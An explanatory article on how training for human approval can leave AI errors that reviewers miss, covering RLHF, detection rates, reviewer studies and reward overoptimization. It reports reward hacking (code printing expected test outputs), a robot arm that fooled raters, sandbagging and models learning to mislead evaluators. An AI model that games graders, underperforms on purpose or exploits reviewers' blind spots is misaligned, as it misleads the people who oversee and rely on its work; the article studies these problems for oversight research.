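# Natural model errors and errors shaped by optimizing for human approval

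## What is the difference between a natural error and one shaped by optimization?

Natural errors come from limits in an AI model's knowledge or skill. Developers also train many models to produce outputs that people approve of, and this training can remove the mistakes that reviewers notice while keeping the ones they miss. A mistake that remains or becomes more common for that reason is an approval-shaped error. A reviewer who is good at finding natural errors may be bad at finding approval-shaped ones, so the difference affects how far to trust human review.

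A natural error and one shaped by optimization can look alike. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder named /safedir. ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's full path starts with the name of that folder. This is insecure because files in a folder named /safedir-old can also pass the check, and a link inside /safedir can point to a file elsewhere.

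A model might write that line because it learned the check from programmers who write it that way, and nothing in its training covered how an attacker would get around it.

Or suppose the developers trained the model on the verdicts of hurried reviewers. Each reviewer ran two quick tests, opening a file in /safedir (which should work) and a file in an unrelated folder (which should not). Programs that crashed or opened the wrong file got bad marks, and over many rounds of training the model stopped writing them. The insecure check passes both tests, so it got good marks and the model kept writing it.

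Or the model wrote a perfectly safe function, and a researcher swapped in the insecure check to find out whether reviewers would notice.

The code can be identical in all of these cases, and a reviewer who sees only the code is equally likely to catch the bug each time. The cases differ in the process that produced the bug, and therefore in the other errors that process produces. Among a thousand flawed programs from the model that had not learned better, many may fail the first time anyone runs them. Few will fail that way if they come from the model trained against quick tests, because training removed those errors. Programs with planted bugs will contain whatever errors people thought worth planting.

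The way researchers collect errors also affects which kinds they end up studying. McAleese and colleagues built one of their test sets from model-written code in which a human rater had already pointed out a clear problem. They note that these bugs are closer to what models really produce but typically easier to spot, because a person had already found each one.

### The kinds of error

A *natural error* comes from limits in a model's knowledge or skill, and no process has selected it for escaping review. Natural errors can still be unfamiliar to people. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes" that do not resemble human ones. Their example is an AI system doing research that writes a test for hidden goals and names the file scheming_test.py, which reveals the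 test to the model taking it.

An *approval-shaped error* remains, or becomes more common, because training or selection favoured outputs that human reviewers approve of. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the standard example, in which researchers wanted a robot arm to grasp an object, and people watching through a single camera rated its attempts. The arm learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. Training made this position more common because it earned good ratings, which doesn't require any intention to deceive.

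A *grader-shaped error* remains because it passes an automatic check, such as a test suite or a grading model. For example, a program might print the answers its tests expect without solving the problem. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as a familiar hazard of strong optimization, in which the outputs satisfy the checker but the behaviour departs from what the developers intended.

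A *planted error* is one that a person or a model inserts on purpose to test reviewers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers drew up a taxonomy of 62 categories of error in experimental psychology papers, used it to create 100 errors, and put ten into each paper. To get errors of high enough quality, they had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, so that a careful reader should notice that important information was missing.

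A *strategic error* is a flaw that a model knowingly introduces to serve its own goal. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, would be an example. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the usual evidence for sandbagging is that a model gives a wrong answer under one set of instructions and readily gives the right one under another. In the experiments the paper describes, however, the researchers supplied the motive through the instructions, so these cases come close to strategic errors but don't quite show that the model had a goal of its own.

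In a strategic error, unlike an approval-shaped one, the model knows better. A sandbagging model has the right answer available, whereas the robot arm need not know that it is failing. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, accordingly treats the difficulty of evaluating AI-produced research as a separate problem from AI systems that scheme to undermine it. Even if scheming were solved, people would still have to tell good work from bad.

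An *illegible error* is one that reviewers miss because they cannot follow the work, whatever caused the error. Bowkis and colleagues worry about arguments that rest on concepts so foreign to human thinking that a person could read every line and still be unable to tell whether the conclusion follows.

A single error can therefore belong to several kinds. A false step in a proof that no reviewer understands is illegible. It is also natural if the model simply made a mistake, or approval-shaped if training rewarded proofs that were too difficult for reviewers to challenge. A bug that got past both hurried raters and a test suite during training is both approval-shaped and grader-shaped. By definition, no error is natural and approval-shaped at the same time, but a natural error can become approval-shaped. The insecure file check might begin as ignorance and then survive because reviewers kept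 approving it, at which point it counts as approval-shaped.

### How training on human approval works

The best-known way to train a model on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error so that it earns a higher score. Having people give every score would take too much of their time, because such systems can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead trained a scoring function on a limited number of human comparisons, then trained the system to score highly on that function.

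In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert treats their recipe as canonical. They hired about 40 contractors and began by having them write examples of good answers for the model to imitate.

1. Ratings. The contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

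2. The reward model. Ouyang and colleagues trained a second model to predict those rankings. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The difference between two scores gives the predicted probability that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B:

 P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible.

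3. Training against the reward model. The language model now answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is roughly

 r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

 where π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the model gave it before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term discourages the model from drifting far from where it started, which limits how hard it can exploit flaws in the reward model.

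Nobody has to read the answers in the last step. Human opinion enters only through the reward model, which was trained on people's earlier comparisons. Developers can collect new comparisons of the newer model's answers and repeat the process, but the contractors' preferences still can't reflect flaws that nobody noticed.

RLHF was once nearly synonymous with the training a language model receives after its initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert now describes it as one part of that later stage. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores the model by checking, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. If the check is imperfect, it can produce errors shaped by the grader even though no human rater is involved.

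### True correctness, human judgement and the training score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways of assigning a value to an output.

True correctness is what the developers want, for instance that the function never opens a file outside /safedir. Checking this usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for routine use. Human judgement is what people say about the output in practice, often working alone and under time pressure. The training score approximates human judgement, and a computer can calculate it quickly enough to do so millions of times. In RLHF the score is normally the reward model's output, but it can be simpler. Wen and colleagues gave full marks to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, as a stand-in for the checks that hurried people make.

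In an experiment, even true correctness has to be measured. Wen and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes every test in a set that people wrote without a time limit, with an average of 34 tests per problem. These tests are far more thorough than a quick look, but a program could in principle pass them all and still contain a bug.

The insecure file check fails on true correctness but does well on the other two. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a different kind of failure. During training, a model starts to write answers unlike any the reward model learned from, and the reward model becomes inaccurate. The score keeps rising while the answers stop matching what people prefer. This error is grader-shaped because a reward model is an automatic check, and human review can still stop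 it because a person would reject the answer.

Errors shaped by optimizing for approval arise where human judgement differs from correctness, so human review misses them. Wen and colleagues call the resulting misleading behaviour U-Sophistry, where the U stands for "unintended" by developers.

### Detection rate and false positive rate

Two numbers describe how well reviewers do on flawed work. The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that they reject, and the false positive rate is the share of flawed outputs that they accept as correct. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 programs, half of them flawed (the counts are invented):

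| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed programs | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct programs | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The detection rate is 70 out of 100, or 70%, and the false positive rate is 30%. They add up to 100% because every verdict is either accept or reject. If reviewers could also answer "unsure", and those answers were counted separately, the two rates would add up to less than 100%.

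Here, "positive" means a verdict of "this is correct", as it does in Wen and colleagues' work. In work on finding bugs, "positive" often means that the reviewer reports a flaw, so a false positive is a false alarm. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* uses the term that way, and by that definition the false positives in the table would be the 10 correct programs that the reviewer rejected. False alarms matter too, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless.

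Neither rate measures how many flawed outputs the reviewer accepts in total. If a second model wrote only 40 flawed programs out of 200, but the errors were so well hidden that the reviewer accepted 60% of them, 24 flawed programs would get through, compared with 30 from the model in the table. The second model's bugs would be harder to catch, but fewer of them would reach its users. A rise in the false positive rate is therefore evidence that errors have become harder to catch, but whether the model has become more dangerous to rely on also depends on how often it is wrong.

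### Plans that people must approve

The question becomes pressing when one AI system proposes plans, people or other systems evaluate them, and further systems carry out the approved ones. Eric Drexler, of the University of Oxford, calls this an "open agency" and recommends it over a single opaque agent that both plans and acts. *roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* summarises a related design by the researcher Davidad, which separates three tasks: learning a model of the world and of what people want, planning, and acting. People in these designs have a role like the "approver", one of five that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes for people who work with an AI agent. Drexler stresses that arbitrarily capable models could fill any role in an open agency, so separating the roles does not make the planner weaker. Even if the planner were superhuman, making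 better plans than any human expert can, people would still have to approve or reject its proposals.

Anyone relying on this arrangement would want to know how many bad plans the evaluators catch. Testing them on flawed plans gives a detection rate, but that rate is an average over the particular errors in the test. If those errors were natural and the planner's training rewarded approval, the evaluators will face a different population of errors from the one they were tested on. A detection rate of 70% on natural errors may then be weak evidence of their rate on approval-shaped ones.

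## Which kinds of error have human reviewers been tested on?

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, researchers need to know which pieces of work are flawed. Some plant errors, some collect errors that someone has already found, and some choose tasks such as programming, where a computer can test the answer. Each choice affects how hard the errors are to find.

The clearest numbers on human reviewers come from planted errors, even though models produce plenty of natural ones. Many of the errors that researchers call natural come from models that had already been trained on human approval.

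### Caught bugs and planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues used both kinds of bug in their 2024 study. They were building CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code, to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers catch more mistakes. The study is now dated, and it used short Python programs written by the ChatGPT of the time. But the researchers were unusually open about where the bugs came from.

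McAleese and colleagues used natural bugs that raters had already caught, and also paid contractors to plant bugs by editing code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function should return several separate empty lists. After the edit, it returns the same list several times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

The contractors also checked each planted bug against an AI critic, which had to miss it in at least one of three attempts. If the critic kept spotting the bug, the contractor made it trickier. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both AI critics and the research team. The planted bugs therefore went through a selection similar to the one that shapes errors when a model is optimized for human approval.

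The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline a task, which they did 4% of the time. Each reviewer wrote a critique. Other contractors, who could see a description of the known bug, then rated whether the critique had pointed it out. This is a stricter test than asking whether the reviewer would reject the program, because a reviewer could reject it for the wrong reason.

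CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues show the shares in a bar chart without giving exact figures. They think the contractors did worse mainly because their reviews were shorter. Contractors also sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, such as how a particular Python library works, and some of the bugs were hard.

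On the natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. This figure measures which critique they judged better overall, not how many bugs were detected. Their instructions told them to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided trivial complaints. OpenAI's own summary, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), also gives 63%, but for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. Both are right, since the paper reports 62.8% against people and 62.7% against ChatGPT. On the planted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The narrower lead on natural bugs would be expected if those bugs were easier for people.

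Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained planted bugs. The version without an added search step compared more favorably with ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs.

Even so, the planted bugs were useful for training. The production version of ChatGPT had received much more training than CriticGPT, so McAleese and colleagues also made a ChatGPT-style critic with an amount of training closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT caught more of the natural problems than this critic and made fewer spurious complaints. In an automated evaluation judged by GPT-4, critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known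 bug to refer to.

All of this concerns an AI critic, so it doesn't show whether a person's score on planted errors predicts their score on natural ones.

### Why already-caught errors overstate detection

A test made only of bugs that have already been caught overestimates how well reviewers catch bugs. The size of this bias depends on how much bugs vary in how hard they are to catch.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle (the numbers are invented). Any reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each obvious error and a 10% chance of catching each subtle one. A reviewer who sees all 100 will catch 50 on average, a detection rate of 50%.

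If a researcher keeps only the errors that one reviewer caught, the set will contain, on average, 45 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones. A second reviewer will catch about 41 of those 50, so the measured detection rate is 82%, even though the second reviewer is no better than the first.

In general, let p be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer catches a particular error. If two reviewers' results are related only through the difficulty of the error, then

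 detection rate on caught errors = E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

where E[p] is the average of p over all the model's errors, which is the true detection rate, and Var(p) is the variance, which measures how much the errors differ in difficulty. In the example E[p] is 0.5 and Var(p) is 0.16, which gives 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82. Variance is never negative, so the collection of caught errors never understates detection. It gives the right answer only when every error is equally hard to catch.

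An error that no reviewer can catch never enters the collection. This is a particular problem with approval-shaped errors, which raters tend to miss.

Conversely, a collection of errors that the first reviewer missed would be too hard. In the invented example, it contains 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones, and a second reviewer catches only 18% of the 50.

McAleese and colleagues did something similar with real data. They took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code, and had CriticGPT look for problems. When it reported one, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate run without critiques, a second rater lowered a "flawless" answer's rating that much only 6% of the time.

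The difference between 24% and 6% is partly due to CriticGPT selecting which answers people reviewed in the first run. Some of the problems may also have been imaginary, since OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing a problem that a model invented. Neither number is a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the "flawless" answers were flawed. Still, the numbers suggest that raters had approved some answers with serious problems, which a test set made only of caught errors would have left out.

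### Errors found by running tests

For programming tasks, a researcher can avoid this bias by running each program against a set of tests, so errors enter the collection whether or not a person would have noticed them.

McAleese and colleagues tested reviewers on problems from programming competitions. They paired a ChatGPT solution that passed the tests with one that failed, and contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early AI critic did not help significantly. The researchers had to sample ChatGPT many times to find passing solutions to the hardest problems. They suspect the critics struggled because far more computing power had gone into finding the solutions than into criticising them.

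Guessing would be right half the time in this task, so the accuracy is not directly comparable with a detection rate. A reviewer can also use one program to find the flaw in the other, which isn't possible when there is only one program to review for approval.

Tests also let researchers study what natural bugs look like. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, examined 333 programs that had failed their tests. The programs came from three older models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. In one example, Codex had to write a function that lists the options a command-line program accepts. Its code looks reasonable, but the last line makes the result wrong by sorting the options, which the task did not require.

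Tambon and colleagues grouped the bugs into ten patterns, including missing corner cases, references to things that don't exist and unrequested additions such as sorting. They argue that a human programmer would rarely make that last kind of mistake. According to *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), however, Fan and colleagues concluded that Codex's code shares common mistakes with code written by people.

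This disagreement matters for planted errors because contractors may not think to insert a bug that no programmer would make. But catalogues of bugs do not measure how often people catch them, and neither does *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025). That review of earlier studies found that functional bugs and stability bugs were the most frequently reported categories, but how common a bug is does not show how hard it is to find.

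### Summaries written to mislead

Two years before CriticGPT, another team at OpenAI had tested people on both unmodified and deliberately flawed text in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). People looked for problems in summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer passage, such as a story's setting. One summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in a video game.

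OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) used three summaries for each question. A model wrote one, a person wrote another honestly, and the same person wrote a third with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. Some reviewers evaluated each summary with the help of eight model-written critiques, and different reviewers evaluated it without them. None of the reviewers had seen the passage before. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. According to the paper, evaluating a summary takes only about 10 minutes.

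Reviewers working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries, and reviewers with AI help did so in 78%. For the misleading summaries, Saunders and colleagues asked each writer to describe the intended flaw and then check whether the reviewers had found it. Reviewers working alone found it 27% of the time, and those with AI help found it 45% of the time.

The 54% and 27% figures measure different things, so they don't show that people caught natural errors twice as often as planted ones. The first is the share of all the model's summaries that drew at least one criticism. Some of those summaries may have had nothing wrong with them, and some of the criticisms may have been minor or mistaken. The second is the share of known flaws that reviewers identified. A reviewer who missed the planted flaw but noticed a different problem would count as a success under the first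 measure and a failure under the second. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, unaided reviewers made an average of 0.18 valid criticisms per misleading summary about problems its writer had not intended.

Unlike the 54%, the 27% is therefore a detection rate, though only for a particular kind of planted error. It is still strikingly low, given that the reviewers had as much time as they wanted and the task was not difficult.

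The model summaries also show that natural errors can become harder to find without any training on approval. The models learned by imitating human examples and were not rewarded for pleasing a rater. Reviewers still found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% for the worst. Better writing could explain much of this difference, but when Saunders and colleagues looked only at summaries in which a person had found a flaw, AI critics still had more trouble producing a helpful critique of the larger models' work. A drop in detection between an older model and a newer one therefore doesn't by itself show that optimization for approval caused it.

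### Research reports, scientific reviews and plans

More recent studies have given people harder material, but most of their numerical results still depend on planted errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist, who had published in the relevant field, proposed the research questions and chose the three reports they felt most confident about.

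A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Huang and colleagues made the false ones by changing sentences from real reports, following a list of mistakes they had seen models make, including invented references, reversed cause and effect, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The errors are therefore planted, but modelled on natural ones. Planting errors took much less work than searching for them, because checking one difficult claim from scratch can take hours, while the researchers only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong.

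The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five claims were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80%. If a correct judgement means only telling supported claims from unsupported ones, the specialists caught between 51% and 76% of the false claims. The rate would be 51% if they accepted every true claim and 76% if they rejected every true claim.

These reviewers also knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, which probably made them more careful than an ordinary reader. In later rounds, they compared evidence from AI systems that disagreed with the existing verdicts, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. They did much better when settling a specific dispute than when they had to find the problem alone.

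Other researchers have left the AI output as it was, which makes missed errors difficult to count. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One expert thought an AI reviewer's complaint about a paper's code seemed correct, but admitted to not having gone through all of the code. Another used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to check a complaint. These are sensible ways to deal with a heavy workload, but if the experts' verdicts serve as the answer key, any error in a review that the experts and their tools both miss will count as correct.

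In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people rated answers from several anonymised chatbots over three rounds, with different tasks and rating forms in each. As the tasks became denser, the raters relied more on surface features, and well-written wrong answers passed as credible. The raters also tended to confuse qualities such as correctness, relevance and consistency. These findings help explain how an error might get past a reviewer, but they don't show how often this happens.

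Two studies from 2025 come closer to the case of a person approving an AI planner's proposals. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* measured how much people trusted a language model's plans for problems written in a formal language, and how accurately they judged those plans. Letting the model refine its plan showed signs of raising trust without making people's judgements more accurate. The same model produced the refined plan, so the extra trust may have been unwarranted.

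In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people worked with AI agents that planned everyday tasks and then carried them out in a simulation. Participants had anywhere from no control to full control over the planning and the execution. The researchers suspect that participants easily overlooked some steps that were wrong but convincing.

### Do most studies use natural errors?

The table sorts the tests that give some indication of how often unaided people catch errors by where the errors came from.

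| Study | Task | Source of errors | Reviewers | Time allowed | Detection rate or nearest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Criticise summaries | Planted by the human writer | Paid labellers | No limit | 27% of planted flaws |
| Huang and colleagues | Check claims in research reports | Planted, modelled on real AI mistakes | PhD-level specialists | Hard claims can take hours | Between 51% and 76%, inferred from 60.8% accuracy |
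| McAleese and colleagues | Review code | Planted by contractors and checked against an AI critic | Contractors with a median of 5 years' Python | Median of about 50 minutes taken | Lower than both AI critics; shown only in a chart |
| McAleese and colleagues | Review code | ChatGPT errors that a rater had already caught | Same pool | Median of about 50 minutes taken | No rate; human critiques were comprehensive more often than on planted bugs |
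| McAleese and colleagues | Pick the correct program from a pair | ChatGPT errors found by tests | Same pool | 20 minutes, without running code | No rate; accuracy fell as problems got harder |
| Saunders and colleagues | Criticise summaries | Unmodified output of a model trained by imitation | Paid labellers | No limit | No rate; 54% of all summaries drew a criticism |

The only two rows in the table that give a percentage for the share of errors caught, one of them as a range, both come from planted errors. The claim that most studies use natural errors is therefore poorly supported here, although people have judged a lot of unmodified AI output, including the scientific reviews and chatbot answers that are missing from the table. The set of studies is small, and a practical reason for the pattern is that planting an error is often the easiest way to know where it is.

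Some of the "naturally occurring" bugs that McAleese and colleagues collected from ChatGPT could also have been shaped by optimizing for human approval, even though they came from unmodified output. ChatGPT had already gone through RLHF, and the people who reviewed the bugs came from the same pool that had rated answers for its training.

The summaries from Saunders and colleagues' model are better examples of natural errors, because that model was trained only to imitate human examples, but there was no answer key to check them against. To separate the two kinds of error, researchers need to compare a model's answers before and after training on human approval, using a reliable measure of correctness, as Wen and colleagues did.

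## Why would optimizing for approval leave errors that are harder to see?

Suppose an AI planner proposes 100 plans for building a warehouse, and people approve or reject each one (the numbers are invented). Seventy plans are sound. Twenty have a visible flaw, such as an opening date before the steel arrives. Ten have foundations too weak for the soil, which reviewers can't see because they have no soil data. Reviewers approve 90% of the sound plans and 20% of those with a visible flaw. They also approve 90% of those with the hidden flaw, because these look like sound plans.

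The reviewers reject 17 of the 30 flawed plans, or 57% (16 with a visible flaw and one with a hidden flaw). They approve the other 13.

Suppose a second group of reviewers, with the same approval rates, sees only the 76 approved plans. Of these plans, 17% are flawed. If the verdicts are independent, so that a plan's chance of approval depends only on its kind, the reviewers catch only 32% of the flawed ones. The table shows the results of repeating this process, with each row scaled to 100 plans.

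| Review | Sound | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Share of flawed plans caught | Flawed plans missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 70 | 20 | 10 | 57% | 13.0 |
| Second | 82.9 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 32% | 11.7 |
| Third | 86.4 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 16% | 11.4 |
| After endless repetition | 87.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 10% | 11.3 |

The reviewers are as good as they were at the start and would still catch 80% of visible flaws, but earlier rounds have removed nearly all of those flaws. Undetected flaws fall only from 13 to about 11 per 100 plans, because the reviewers would have rejected most of the plans that drop out anyway.

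This requires no intent to deceive, since the planner has no information about the soil and nobody is trying to fool the reviewers. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws on earlier research and likewise attributes the gap between a score and real quality to the score itself, regardless of any intent in the optimizing system.

### When hidden flaws multiply

In the table, the share of plans with hidden flaws rises from 10% to 12.5%, but only because the visibly flawed plans are gone. There is still one plan with a hidden flaw for every seven sound ones.

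Now change one number. Weak foundations are cheaper, so suppose reviewers approve plans with a hidden flaw 95% of the time, slightly more often than sound plans. Each round now multiplies the ratio of hidden-flaw plans to sound ones by 0.95/0.90, an increase of 5.6%. The ratio starts at 1 to 7 and reaches parity after about 36 rounds:

 (1/7) × (0.95/0.90)³⁶ ≈ 1

If the process goes on, nearly every remaining plan will have a hidden flaw, and reviewers will catch 5% of them.

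Flawed work becomes more common relative to sound work only where reviewers approve it more often. If reviewers approved the hidden-flaw plans 85% of the time instead, the ratio of flawed to sound plans would halve about every 12 rounds. So even when reviewers cannot see the flaw, flawed plans gain on sound ones only if they also have something that reviewers like and sound plans lack, such as a lower price.

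### Selection and training

The warehouse example only involves selecting among finished plans. A common way to do this with language models is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to the same prompt and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Selection can't produce anything new, and it is wasteful, since only about three of the original 100 plans would be left after 36 rounds of review.

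Training changes the model that writes the plans, so the next hundred plans can include kinds it would almost never have written before. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model in RLHF learns from samples of its own changing output and may find answers that score highly even though people don't prefer them.

If RLHF struck a perfect balance between the reward and the penalty for drift, the trained model would give each output the probability

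 π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is one possible output for a given prompt, such as one warehouse plan. As before, r is the reward, π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after training, and β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. The function exp(z) is e raised to the power z, where e is about 2.718. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each output by the total over all possible outputs gives probabilities that add up to 1.

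For a hidden-flaw plan h and a sound plan s, the formula gives

 π(h)/π(s) = π₀(h)/π₀(s) × exp((r(h) − r(s))/β)

If the two plans have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same at any optimization strength. But if the flawed plan's reward is half a point higher and β is 0.1, the ratio grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so a ratio of 1 to 7 becomes about 21 to 1. Repeated review follows the same formula, where a plan's reward is the logarithm of its approval rate and 1/β is the number of rounds.

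The formula cannot make an impossible output possible, but a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. With β at 0.1, an output that was a million times rarer than another becomes at least as likely after training if it scores 1.4 points higher. Someone who picked the best of 100 samples from the original model would almost certainly not see that output, so checking a planner's old plans may not reveal the flaws it will have after training.

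*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to show that training makes a given flaw more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among outputs with the flaw than among those without it. When optimization is weak, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. When it is strong, a few flawed outputs with extremely high rewards can make the flaw more common, even if flawed outputs have lower rewards on average.

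Their condition compares flawed outputs with all other outputs, including other flawed ones. This is why the share of plans with hidden flaws rose in the first version of the warehouse example. Reviewers approved those plans 90% of the time, compared with 76% for all plans, even though they approved sound plans just as often.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimized reward models

The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure can be accurate for ordinary outputs and still fail when a system searches for the outputs that score highest.

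*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability before training | True quality | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly. It overrates the third, but that output is so rare that a quick check would probably miss the problem. Under the formula for reward training, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.86 when β is 0.04, because the first output replaces the second. As optimization gets stronger, the third output takes over, and average quality falls to 0.55 when β is 0.005.

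Researchers had often seen models get worse in this way, but measuring it took many expensive human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those comparisons to train smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked its scores from both that model and the gold model.

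The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. To measure the amount of optimization, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. If d is the square root of that number, the gold score followed these curves:

 best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)

 reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

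The constants a and b depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose that curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparison data led to better gold scores. The penalty for drift had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

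Random error in a score would explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the training score, but usually not why it falls. If a score is true quality plus independent random error, and both follow a bell curve with equal spread, about half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), more optimization becomes useless and eventually harmful if extreme errors are common enough compared with extremely good outputs.

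These experiments are four years old and used GPT-3 models, but later researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged quality in these tests, and quality still declined after correcting for length. It is less clear how the curve depends on the amount of comparison data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for this.

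These curves cannot show flaws that human raters miss. Gao and colleagues' gold model stands in for human raters, so a falling gold score means that the training score no longer tracks human judgement. This mismatch produces grader-shaped errors, which people can still reject. If every rater approved warehouses with weak foundations, a perfect imitation of those raters would approve them too, and the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this gap between what raters choose and what people want. Wen and colleagues later studied it with human reviewers.

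Retraining the reward model on fresh human comparisons has the same limit. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimization into k rounds, with new comparisons for each, raises the final gold score by b·d·log k. But that score still reflects only what the raters notice.

### What raters reward besides correctness

Hidden flaws multiply only if raters sometimes prefer flawed work to sound work. A confident tone, for example, can cause this.

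In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, and another group to rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

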